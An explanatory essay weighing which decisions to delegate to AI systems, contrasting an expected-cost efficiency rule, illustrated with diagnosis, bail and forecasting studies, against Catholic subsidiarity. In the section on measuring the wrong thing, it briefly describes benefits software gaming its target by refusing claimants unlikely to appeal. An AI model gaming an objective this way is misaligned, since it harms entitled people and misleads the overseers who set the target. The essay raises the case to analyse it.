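# Which decisions to delegate to AI systems and which to reserve for humans: subsidiarity, human control and efficiency

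## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting software settle a matter that a person or an institution would otherwise settle. Expert systems, early programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge, already took over some routine decisions (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, 2026). AI agents are newer, and they pursue a goal through a series of actions without approval for each one. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) contrasts language models, "copilots" that produce content on request, with agents, "autopilots" that plan and act on a user's behalf.

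Such systems now reach ordinary users. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. The user must still approve each payment made through the wallet that OpenAI launched for these agents in November, though the goal is to give the agents more control eventually, according to Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. Utah has authorised a one-year pilot, ending in October 2027, in which an AI system writes first prescriptions for acne treatments. A physician approves each prescription at the start; in later stages the system issues them itself and physicians review them afterwards (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*,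 ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

### Task, advice, decision and authority

People who talk of "letting the AI do it" may mean handing over a task, advice, a decision or decision authority. A task is a piece of work towards an end that somebody else has set. When a patient has high blood pressure and may need a drug, the tasks include taking the readings, checking the patient's other medicines for interactions and sending the prescription to a pharmacy. Advice is a view about what to do, which the person who receives it is free to ignore. A decision selects one course, whether that is one of several drugs or no drug at all, and rules out the others. Decision authority is the recognised power to settle a matter so that others must treat it as settled. The pharmacist dispenses the drug and the insurer processes the claim because a licensed prescriber has signed the prescription.

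These things are often separate. A medical student may work out the right drug, but the pharmacist will not dispense it on the student's word. A doctor who signs the software's proposals without reading them has the authority, but the software has in effect chosen the drug. Utah openly separates choosing the drug from the authority to prescribe it. Even where the AI system issues a prescription itself, the prescription goes out under the licence of a human physician, who remains the prescriber of record, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This arrangement establishes who answers for a mistake, though it leaves open how much the physician controls.

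Authority also differs from autonomy. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), authority determines which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy is how independently it makes them in practice. Clinic software that may only renew existing prescriptions, but does so overnight with nobody watching, has narrow authority and high autonomy. Software that may propose changes to every part of a patient's treatment, but waits for a doctor at each step, has much broader authority and very little autonomy. A regulator would need quite different rules for the two systems.

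Delegation means giving another party the power to settle a matter, as opposed to asking it for advice. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it involves more than dividing up work, because it also assigns responsibility and authority, and so brings in accountability for the outcome. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation more narrowly, as the transfer of authority to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. This definition works well when instructions are exact, but the same paper observes that AI agents interpret vague and incomplete instructions, which gives them discretion over how to carry them out. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. In assigning this one task, the user also hands over many decisions, probably without noticing, such as which platforms the agent may use, when it should come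 back for consent, and whether it may pass some of the work to other agents.

Delegating a power is also different from giving it away. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns software that operates people's online accounts, defines the right to delegate as revocable and limited in scope, with the account holder remaining the principal, the party for whom the software acts. The paper notes that without the power to revoke, delegation starts to look like a transfer of the account. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) has a similar definition for AI agents in general, in which the principal transfers a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act, but keeps the authority that the mandate records. An agent that enlists a second agent cannot pass on more authority than it has. A doctor who lets software renew blood-pressure prescriptions can withdraw the permission at any time. That safeguard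 is weaker if, after ten years, nobody at the clinic remembers how to do the renewals.

When one person delegates to another, the agent knows things that the principal does not and may have different aims. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Kolt finds the same problems of information, discretion and loyalty in AI agents, and doubts that the usual remedies will work for them. An employer can pay a human agent by results, monitor the work and sue over a breach. These methods may fail with software that makes decisions people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale no supervisor can match.

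### Levels of automation

Engineers have long described the shift from advice to independent action as a series of levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it, and the car industry has its own scale for driving automation. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) summarises the Parasuraman scale, in which the computer gives no help at level one and decides everything and acts on its own at level ten. At the levels between, it may suggest several options, suggest one, act once a human approves, or act and then inform the human.

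The clinic could run the same software at four of these settings.

- **It lists options.** The screen shows four drugs with their side effects, and the doctor picks one. This is advice, although a drug missing from the list has little chance of reaching the patient.
- **It recommends one.** The screen shows one drug with reasons, and nothing happens until the doctor signs. The doctor still decides, provided that the doctor actually considers the recommendation.
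- **It acts unless stopped.** The software prepares the prescription and sends it at six o'clock unless the doctor cancels it.
- **It acts alone.** The prescription goes out at once, and the doctor can read about it later in a log.

The largest change is from software that recommends an action to software that acts unless stopped, though the two might look almost identical on screen. If a doctor does nothing, the patient goes without a prescription under the first arrangement but receives one under the second. The doctor can still veto the prescription, but the software decides every case the doctor never opens. European data-protection law has separate rules for decisions that software makes without human involvement, so it can matter a great deal whether a busy doctor's silence counts as involvement.

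*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle or needs a signature for a consequential step. An observer can only read the log and press an emergency off-switch. A doctor who can cancel individual prescriptions therefore has more power than an observer but less than an approver who must sign every prescription.

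Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined job. Even if the clinic's software could prescribe alone, that would not settle whether it should, just as a senior nurse's skill does not settle what nurses may sign. Trumpler and colleagues offer some experimental support from the beer distribution game, a simulated supply chain in which each firm orders stock from the next. The agents' autonomy was only weakly linked to costs, and higher autonomy helped firms far from the final customer but harmed those close to it. One simulation of stock orders is weak evidence about clinics, but it does count against the assumption that more autonomy means better results.

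How much to delegate depends partly on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list several relevant features, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, and whether anyone can undo it. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, is irreversible. Success in some tasks also depends on preference, so a human normally has to specify what counts as good. Prescribing a blood-pressure drug combines these features. The doctor can check the dose against a guideline and change the drug next month, but a guideline can't determine whether a patient would rather put up with dizziness or a higher risk of stroke.

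### Which human, and which institution

The patient's preference shows a limit of the ladder. Its rungs describe only a machine and its user, who in the clinic is the doctor. They leave out the patient who takes the drug and the insurer who pays for it.

Three kinds of decider can make most decisions of this sort: AI agents; individual humans, such as the patient or the doctor; and institutions, such as clinics, insurers, companies, regulators and ministries, which decide through rules and offices. Suppose the clinic's patients object to the software and demand that a human choose their drugs. The patient could choose after the doctor explains the options, or the doctor could choose. The insurer could also choose, by paying for only one drug, or the health ministry could, by making one drug the first treatment for the whole country. Humans decide in each case, but a patient may have less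 say over a ministry's rule than over software that at least used the patient's own history. The question "AI or human?" is therefore too coarse, because "human" can mean anyone from the patient to the state.

The other half is just as imprecise. The software might belong to the patient, the clinic or the insurer, and an insurer's system that refuses claims shifts power in a very different direction from a patient's agent that contests the refusals. People are also not always the ones who delegate. Tomašev and colleagues point to ride-hailing and logistics firms, where software allocates and sequences tasks for human workers and sets their performance measures. The software manages these workers on the company's behalf.

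Many decisions can be divided among different parties. Software that only sorts the morning's patients by urgency prescribes nothing, but it determines whom the doctor sees first. In Utah's acne pilot, state regulators approve the limits on what the system may prescribe, a physician holds the licence, and the patient can ask for a human doctor at any time. Assigning each part involves choosing a level of decision-maker as well as deciding whether to use a machine. These levels run from the person through family, association and locality to the state, a union of states or a global company.

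### Subsidiarity and three other answers

Subsidiarity is the principle that a larger or higher body should not take over what a smaller or lower one can do, and should help it where it falls short. Its two main sources are Catholic social teaching and European Union law. In Catholic teaching, it protects persons, families and associations from absorption by larger powers, above all the state. In EU law, it governs when the Union may act in place of its member states, and its general aim, according to the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, is to guarantee a lower authority a degree of independence from a higher one. Outside the areas where it alone has authority, the Union may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve an objective and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. Both parts of the principle matter in the clinic,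 where software can help doctor and patient choose well by laying out the options, but replaces them if it makes the choice itself.

Subsidiarity is one of four positions on how to divide decisions among AI systems, people and institutions. It leaves a decision with the smallest or nearest decider able to make it, and has larger bodies support that decider before they replace it. The efficiency argument gives each decision to whoever gets the best results at the lowest cost, taking errors into account, so software that prescribes better and more cheaply than the doctor should prescribe. Those who require meaningful human control would let software act as long as its behaviour responds to human reasons and someone remains responsible for it. Defenders of reserved decisions hold that a human must make certain decisions even if a machine would make them more accurately.

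## The efficiency position: give each decision to whoever decides it best

The efficiency argument starts from the harm that bad decisions do to people. If software would misdiagnose fewer patients than the doctor who now sees them, leaving the decision to the doctor causes some patients avoidable harm, and anyone who insists on the doctor owes those patients a reason. By the same reasoning, software should lose the decision if doctors came to do better. On this view, software should be compared with the doctor a patient would actually get, not with an ideal one who has an hour for each patient and a specialist nearby. In some places, the alternative to software is no doctor at all.

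Yang and Zhai (2025) make a similar point in terms of optimisation in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*. Limiting what an agent may decide rules out some courses of action, and the best one may be among them. They accept that safety can justify such limits, but each limit may still lead to worse decisions. They don't estimate how much worse.

### The expected-cost rule

The position comes down to a rule. List the kinds of error a decider can make, multiply the frequency of each by its cost, and add up the results. Then add the running cost, which is mostly salaries for a human and computing and maintenance for a machine. Delegate to the machine if its total is lower. If *p* is the rate of each kind of error, *c* the cost of one such error and *r* the running cost, the rule is to delegate when

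Σ *p*(machine) × *c* + *r*(machine) < Σ *p*(human) × *c* + *r*(human)

For example, an office that decides claims for a disability benefit can refuse someone who is entitled to the money (a wrongful refusal) or pay someone who is not (a wrongful grant). The invented numbers below are per 100 claims and assume equal running costs. One wrongful grant counts as one unit of harm.

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a refusal costs 5 |
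|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Machine | 5 | 1 | 6 | 26 |

The machine gets 94 claims right and the human 92. If both kinds of error count equally, the machine does better, with 6 errors against 8. If a wrongful refusal counts five times as much as a wrongful grant, the human does better, with a weighted total of 24 against 26. The totals are equal, at 16, when a wrongful refusal counts three times as much.

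Running costs can move that point a long way. Suppose the machine saves the office a sum equivalent to ten wrongful grants on every 100 claims. The machine is then the better choice until a wrongful refusal is thirteen times as bad as a wrongful grant. A cheap machine can therefore pass the test even though it makes the more serious error more often and leaves more entitled people without money.

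So the rule can't be applied until someone has judged how serious each kind of error is. A wrongful grant costs the treasury a known amount, but a wrongful refusal may lead to a claimant losing their home, and accuracy figures don't show how many wrongful grants would be as bad as that. A legislature could make this judgement when it sets how much evidence a claimant must provide, a ministry could make it in guidance, or a contractor's engineer could make it by choosing the score above which the software grants a claim. If nobody considers the matter, software trained to get the most cases right will weight the two errors equally. Caseworkers also weigh the two errors against each other, probably each in a different way, and they don't write down how.

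Defenders of the efficiency position can reasonably reply that people should decide how much weight each kind of error gets and leave the rest to the machine. Engineers can often adjust software once they know the weights. If they set the benefits software to grant more readily, it might make 2 wrongful refusals and 8 wrongful grants. If a wrongful refusal counts five times as much as a wrongful grant, the software's weighted total is 18, compared with 24 for the human. A fair comparison uses the software after it has been adjusted to the weights the office has chosen.

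That reply works best where the same weighting of outcomes can serve everybody. The patient with high blood pressure is a harder case, because patients differ in how much dizziness they would accept for a lower risk of stroke. Each patient has to make that judgement before anyone can apply the rule to them.

### Machines against humans working alone

The claim that machines often decide better is older than modern AI. *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (Meehl, 1954) reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' judgement with simple formulas on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly ahead in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis,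 humans were clearly ahead in 6% to 16%, and the two were roughly level in the rest.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) applied machine learning to the question. In New York City, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers made use of the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges release more people than others. They took defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose the riskiest of them for jail, until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. They could then compare failures to appear among the people left free by the algorithm and by the stricter judges.

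In their simulation, the algorithm could cut failures by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more failures. Both results come from the same ranking of defendants by risk. To choose between them, somebody has to judge how much jail time is justified to prevent one missed hearing, which is the same problem the benefits office has.

The most striking recent results come from medicine. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a language model act as a panel of doctors working through a case together. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), most medical AI receives all the symptoms and test results at once, whereas MAI-DxO chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and revises its possible diagnoses as answers come in. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025),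 the first paper on the system, describes a hospital patient in alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary model fixated on antibiotic poisoning, ordered brain scans and reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of tests. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

In that first version, 21 generalist doctors diagnosed difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They were right 20% of the time, at an average test cost of $2,963. One setting of MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time for $2,396, and the most accurate setting was right 85.5% of the time for $7,184. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the doctors had worked without textbooks or colleagues, and that 21 doctors were too few to support broad conclusions.

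The version that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 answers part of this. It used 304 journal cases and added 325 emergency department records. One AI system released information from the records on request, and another graded the final diagnosis. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83.2% of the journal cases and 80.3% of the emergency cases, while generalist doctors averaged 36.1% and 46.8%. The doctors could now consult books and online references on the journal cases. Without these references, they scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The references therefore raised the doctors' score by 14 points, which still left them 47 points behind MAI-DxO.

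This is strong evidence that the system diagnoses hard cases on paper better than a generalist working alone. But hospitals also have specialists, and the study did not compare the system with specialist teams. It also did not measure patients' health. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital in which real patients will talk to the system.

A clinic that wanted to apply the expected-cost rule would know how often the machine is right, but not how its errors divide between false alarms and missed illnesses. This is the most important gap for the rule. The journal cases include no healthy people and no one with a harmless complaint, so, as *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* acknowledges, the researchers could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds an illness that isn't there. The emergency cases have only a single accuracy score, which doesn't separate the two kinds of error either.

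Like MAI-DxO, OpenAI's o1 has outperformed doctors, in another *Science* study that covered a range of diagnostic tasks, some with real emergency cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). The model dates from 2024, so the result probably understates what current systems can do. Even so, epocrates advises doctors to use such models for second opinions until studies have followed patients forward in time.

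Forecasting offers a cleaner test, because nobody can look up the answers in advance and events settle who was right. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 points in the summer. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and programs. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a program stood first and programs held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that builds such programs, but the final result in September supports the account, with AI systems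 taking the top two places, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026).

Under the rule, when two deciders are equally accurate, the decision goes to the one that costs less to run, and ten programs presumably cost less than ten professionals. But programs vary widely in quality. Wilson found that a team of all 274 programs trailed the professionals by 12 points, and that four of the ten professionals beat every program. So an institution that delegates its forecasts has to be able to tell a good program from a mediocre one.

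All these comparisons set a machine against people working without it. Studies of people working with AI have produced a more complicated picture.

### Why a principal might keep a decision from a better machine

Economists have their own reason to doubt that each decision should go to the most accurate decider. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. When the head of a benefits office signs whatever the caseworker recommends, she keeps the formal authority but the caseworker has the real authority. Software similarly has real authority when a doctor signs its prescriptions without reading them.

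In their model, acquiring knowledge takes effort, and people try less hard when they expect someone to overrule them. If the head hands over formal authority as well, the caseworker investigates harder, but the head loses the power to step in where their interests differ, for instance if the caseworker prefers whichever answer closes the file fastest.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) extended this reasoning to machines in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. Their principal chooses between an AI system, whose choices fit the principal's aims more closely, and a human, who must make an effort to learn what each option is worth. A human who doesn't get to decide has less reason to make that effort. If the principal needs the human's effort, the principal may gain by letting the human decide, even though the AI would choose better. The principal may even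 gain by investing less in the AI's reliability, so that the human still has a reason to make the effort.

A second invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 90 of every 100 claims are ordinary and 10 are unusual, and the software can handle only the ordinary ones.

- **The caseworker decides everything.** She investigates with care, and makes 5 errors on the ordinary claims and 1 on the unusual ones, 6 in all.
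- **The software takes the ordinary claims.** It makes only 3 errors on them. The caseworker, who now sees a few odd files a week, stops investigating properly and gets 5 of the 10 unusual claims wrong, which makes 8 in all.

The software decides each of its claims better than a human would, yet the office as a whole does worse by using it. A defender of efficiency can accept this without giving up the position, since the aim was always the lowest total cost. But whoever applies the rule must then count errors across the whole office, and comparing one machine with one human on a fixed set of cases will not show them.

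It is unclear how often this happens in real workplaces. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on AI and the design of work and found only 14 with direct evidence on who should hold decision authority. The argument also weakens as software becomes able to handle the unusual claims, because the office then depends less on the caseworker's effort.

### The costs of delegating

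*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, adds the cost of delegation itself. They borrow from transaction cost economics, which explains why firms do some work themselves even when an outsider would charge less: negotiating with the outsider, monitoring the work and dealing with uncertainty also cost money. They argue that the same holds for AI. Routine work is easy to monitor, but checking a machine's high-stakes work may cost so much that a human is cheaper. In the first benefits example, with both kinds of error priced equally, the machine made two fewer errors per 100 claims. If checking its work costs more than those two errors would, the human is again the better choice.

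They also propose a condition to apply before comparing costs. A delegator should hand over a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective or too expensive to check, the delegator should split the task into pieces that can each be checked, and may assign some of them to humans. In the benefits office, "Is this person entitled?" could be split into smaller questions. Software can check whether the claimant's income is below the limit and whether the medical report is recent. It is much harder to split up the question of whether the claimant's pain makes regular work impossible, and the claim may depend on the answer.

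The delegator can also revise the choice in this framework. It monitors how each human or AI system performs and moves work between them when performance drifts, as long as the gain exceeds the overhead of switching. Since speed, cost, accuracy and privacy conflict, the delegator looks for a Pareto-optimal arrangement, meaning that no alternative is better on one of these measures without being worse on another. There are usually several such arrangements. A fast, cheap office that makes more mistakes and a slow, expensive one that makes fewer can both qualify, so the delegator must still decide how much mistakes matter.

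Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, turns the choice into a matter of degree. An organisation has the AI's recommendation and another from a method it has already validated, and it gives the AI's a weight, α, between 0 and 1:

action taken = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × validated recommendation

If the AI recommends putting 60% of a fund into shares, the older, validated method gives 40%, and the AI's weight, α, is 0.25, the fund puts in 45%. The weight changes with evidence about the AI's reliability, and the AI's stated confidence is only one input. In Dixon's simulations, this policy scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was poor throughout, a simpler policy that quickly fell back on the validated method did better.

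The scheme suits decisions about amounts. A person either qualifies for a pension or doesn't, so an office can't grant 45% of a claim, though it could send a quarter of its claims to the software and watch the results. Dixon's model also contains a setting for how cautious the institution wants to be, so here too somebody has to decide how bad a mistake would be.

### When the office measures the wrong thing

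Critics of the efficiency position point out that a machine optimizes for the objective its designers measured, which may differ from the one they wanted. Tomašev and colleagues describe two forms of this problem. Designers may give a system an incomplete objective, or the system may score well in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. For example, if a benefits office rewards its software for keeping the number of successful appeals low, the software could meet that target by refusing people who are unlikely to appeal.

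The trouble can also arise without such gaming, from how the office counts errors. In the first example, with a wrongful refusal weighted at five, the human had the lower error total, 24 to the machine's 26. Now suppose that half of the people wrongly refused never appeal, and the office never learns of them. It will record 2 wrongful refusals for the human and 2.5 for the machine, while wrongful grants stay at 4 and 1. The totals become 14 for the human and 13.5 for the machine. The office switches to the machine in good faith, and more entitled people go without money.

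Defenders reply that people pursue the wrong objective too, and that a machine's objective is at least written down where others can inspect it. The bail study gives this some support. Judges may care about things the algorithm ignored, such as violent crime or racial disparities, and an algorithm that reduced missed hearings could have made those worse. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. But researchers can only run such checks on outcomes that someone has recorded. For claimants who give up, the office would have to look for the evidence, perhaps by reopening a random sample of refusals each year, and the rule should include the cost of doing so.

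### One model, the same mistake everywhere

Fifty caseworkers make different mistakes. If one is too hard on people with irregular earnings, another may be more generous, and a claimant who reapplies has a fair chance of reaching somebody else. When one model decides every claim, a mistake about irregular earnings affects every claimant who has them, and reapplying doesn't help.

The expected number of errors does not show how likely they are to occur together. Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims, each with a 5% chance of error. If the errors are independent, the office will make about 500, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 50. If the errors are perfectly linked, there is a 95% chance that every decision is right and a 5% chance that all 10,000 are wrong. The expected number is 500 in both cases. No real system is as uniform as the second, but a government would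 have good reason to fear even a mild version of it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if many tasks in a network of AI agents go to similar systems, failures become correlated and can cascade, and that a network built for maximum efficiency may have no spare capacity to absorb them.

Defenders of the efficiency position can reply that human errors are correlated too, since caseworkers share training, guidance and prejudices. Their stronger reply is that a repeated error is easier to fix. Once somebody notices that the software mishandles irregular earnings, engineers can correct it for every office at once, whereas retraining fifty caseworkers takes months and may not work. An institution could also spread its decisions over several models, but adding worse models can reduce accuracy. Wilson's results suggest this, since teams of 30 or more forecasting programs did worse than the team of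 the best ten.

The repair argument depends on somebody noticing the errors. Events will reveal a forecasting program's systematic mistakes, but a benefits system that wrongly refuses the same kind of person may go uncorrected for years, particularly if those people are the least likely to appeal. The efficiency case is therefore strongest where errors come to light quickly and someone can undo them. Elsewhere, an institution that delegates to a single model also needs a way to find unreported errors, such as regular human review of a random sample of the model's decisions.

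## Subsidiarity in Catholic social teaching: help without taking over

According to the efficiency argument, whoever gets better results should make the decision. Catholic social teaching, the doctrine on society that popes have developed since the late nineteenth century, holds that better results do not always justify moving a decision. A government may wrong families or associations by taking over work they could do themselves, even if it does the work well.

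### How the principle developed

Leo XIII expressed the idea in 1891 in *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical (a formal letter from a pope) on the condition of workers. Pius XI named it and stated it as a rule in a 1931 encyclical, *Quadragesimo Anno*. He thought that individualism had destroyed most of the associations between the individual and the state, and that the state had taken over their work and was overwhelmed by it.

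In paragraph 79 of Quadragesimo Anno, Pius XI wrote that it is gravely wrong to take from individuals what they can do by their own initiative and give it to the community. He also called it an injustice, and "a grave evil and disturbance of right order", to give a larger association what smaller ones can do. His reason was that all social activity should help the members of society and "never destroy and absorb them".

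Paragraph 80 says that a state that leaves lesser matters to smaller groups can concentrate on the tasks that it alone can do, which Pius listed as directing, watching, urging and restraining. He expected such a state to have more authority. He also proposed guilds that would unite the employers and workers of each industry. Later popes played that plan down but kept the principle of subsidiarity.

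John Paul II applied the principle to the welfare state in *Centesimus Annus* (1991). The Acton Institute, an American think tank, quotes the rule in paragraph 48 that a higher community should not interfere in the internal life of a lower one and deprive it of its functions. It should support the lower community in case of need and help coordinate its activity with the rest of society. For example, two towns may each run a good ambulance service and still need a higher authority to decide which one answers a call on the boundary. John Paul also argued that direct state intervention wastes people's energies, multiplies bureaucratic agencies and greatly increases spending. He thought the people closest to those in need usually understand the need best.

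The *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church*, a 2004 handbook that the Vatican (2006) also publishes online, organizes these ideas systematically. Paragraphs 185 to 188 extend protection to families and to the economic, cultural, sporting, professional and political groups that people form voluntarily, because each has something original to offer. According to the handbook, monopolies as well as states can undermine subsidiarity. The handbook also derives a duty of participation from the principle. Citizens should take part in the life of their community, and those who govern should inform them, listen to them and involve them. A ministry that designed an excellent service without consulting its users would not meet this requirement.

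### The argument and its weak points

Laid out in premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. People flourish by acting for themselves and with others, as well as by receiving good things.
2. A body that takes over their work deprives them of this activity, even when it does the work well.
3. Larger bodies exist to serve the people and groups within them.
4. So larger bodies owe those people and groups help, and must not absorb what they do.

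The *Compendium* supports the first premise in its chapter on work. It distinguishes the objective side of work (the tools and products) from the subjective side (the activity of a person "capable of deciding about himself"). The subjective side takes priority, so a job has value for the worker beyond what it produces.

To illustrate the second premise, suppose the residents of a few streets cook for their housebound neighbours. The council replaces them with a contractor that delivers better food, but the residents lose the work, the acquaintance with their neighbours and the practice of organising something together. A comparison of the meals would leave out these losses.

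But people don't value every task in this way. If the council offered to do their accounts, the cooks would probably be delighted, and would have more time to cook. The second premise is therefore much stronger for some activities than for others, and we need a way to tell which. The *Compendium* only hints at one, by calling for particular respect for the "fundamental choices" of associations and for choices that nobody else can make for them. Deciding whether to cook for the neighbours at all seems to be such a choice, unlike doing the accounts.

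Pius and John Paul also argued, more practically, that central bodies do other people's work badly. Pius thought that small matters would distract the state from larger ones, and John Paul pointed to cost and to officials who had lost interest in the people they served. A defender of efficiency could accept all these claims, because they are about results. They are also the claims that AI is most likely to undermine. A ministry with good software could handle a million minor cases without neglecting its main work, and perhaps more cheaply than local offices. If central bodies become competent at small matters, the case against letting them take over will depend almost entirely on the claim that people lose something by not acting for themselves.

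### Good enough, or best?

Pius's rule protects what individuals and small groups "can accomplish", even if others could do it better. This is the biggest difference from the efficiency argument, which justifies moving a decision for any improvement that outweighs the drawbacks of moving it.

Suppose the council regards a meals service as adequate if it reaches 85 of every 100 housebound people. The residents reach 88 and the contractor would reach 96, at the same cost. The contractor should have the work on the efficiency argument, but the residents keep it under Pius's rule because they can do it. If they reached only 70, the council should first try to help them, perhaps by paying for a van, and could replace them only if they still fell short.

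The eight people whom the contractor would have fed have a serious complaint against this arrangement. A defender of subsidiarity can answer that the council should reach those eight, for instance by hiring the contractor for them alone, and leave the rest to the residents. That will often work, but some shortfalls can't be fixed this way. If a small hospital's surgeons lose more patients than a large hospital's, nobody can know in advance which patients to send elsewhere.

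Much therefore depends on the standard of adequacy. If it is 96, the residents lose the work under subsidiarity, as they would under efficiency. If it is 50, subsidiarity would protect a service that fails half the people who need it. The papal texts contain no method for setting the standard. The *Compendium* makes the common good the criterion for applying the principle, which rules out ignoring the housebound but doesn't determine a specific number.

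### The ban on taking over and the duty to help

The principle forbids a government to take over and also requires it to help, and a government can meet one demand while violating the other. If the council cancels the money for the van, it takes nothing over but withdraws help that the residents need. If it hires the contractor to replace them, it takes over, however generously it funds the new service. Politicians sometimes invoke subsidiarity to justify cutting public services and leaving the work to charities, but the principle also requires the government to help if the charities can't manage alone.

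The word "subsidiarity" comes from the Latin *subsidium*, meaning help. The *Compendium* describes this help as support, promotion and development, which may be economic, institutional or legal. It also requires that the state not restrict smaller groups' room to act or supplant their initiative, freedom and responsibility. The help should therefore leave its recipients at least as able to act as before.

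In practice, help can shade into replacement. The council might fund the van only if the residents deliver the council's menu, on the council's route, to people on the council's list. The residents still do the driving, but the council has taken most of the decisions. Three questions help to show which side of the line an arrangement falls on:

- **Who settles the matter?** Under the van agreement, the council chooses who gets a meal.
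- **Can the holder refuse the help and carry on?** If the residents can't, the council can dictate terms.
- **Is the holder becoming more capable, or less?** Residents who stop planning routes will forget how to.

The same questions apply to the blood-pressure clinic, where software that recommends a single drug is the hardest case to classify. The software helps the doctor if the doctor weighs its recommendation and could manage without it. After some years of approving every recommendation, the doctor may no longer be able to do either. In that case the software has replaced the doctor's judgment, although nobody decided that it should.

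### When a larger body may step in

Paragraph 188 of the *Compendium* makes an exception to this ban by allowing the state to perform functions that belong to others. For example, the state may have to stimulate the economy when civil society cannot support initiatives on its own, or act against serious social imbalance or injustice. The *Compendium* calls this "institutional substitution" and allows it only in exceptional circumstances and for no longer than is absolutely necessary.

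This exception follows from the argument, because the ban protects people's activity and a group that has collapsed has no activity to protect. If a flood destroys the residents' kitchen, the council takes nothing from them by sending in a contractor. But the council has reason to step in only while the residents can't do the work themselves. A contractor who stays on after they have rebuilt the kitchen is doing work they could do. Properly done, substitution is a form of help, and part of the state's task is to help the people it has replaced act for themselves again.

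Emergency substitution is hard to end. The body that stepped in usually judges whether the emergency is over, and it has staff, a budget and perhaps a sincere belief that it does the job better. Meanwhile, the people it replaced get out of practice. A fixed end date would help, as would letting someone else decide on any extension, but the *Compendium* prescribes neither.

*Quadragesimo Anno* also allows a permanent exception. It concedes that, because conditions have changed, only large associations can now do many things that small ones used to do. Someone who favours delegating to AI could claim that AI is another such change, and that a central system should permanently replace the local benefits office. Pius's wording gives this claim limited support. He wrote of work that small associations *cannot* do any longer, and a benefits office that makes 8 errors per 100 claims can still do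 its work even if a central system makes only 6. The claim would be much stronger if the public came to regard 8 errors as intolerable, which might happen because people's standards tend to rise once something better is available.

### Smallest, closest or proper

Catholic writers disagree about what subsidiarity protects. CAPP-USA's *Subsidiarity*, a guide to Catholic social teaching, defines it as deciding "at the lowest competent level", so the state should do only what individuals and private groups cannot do on their own. Kammer (2013), in *Catholic Social Thought (CST) and Subsidiarity*, instead bases the principle on human dignity and argues that people are most truly human when they make decisions as close as possible to those affected.

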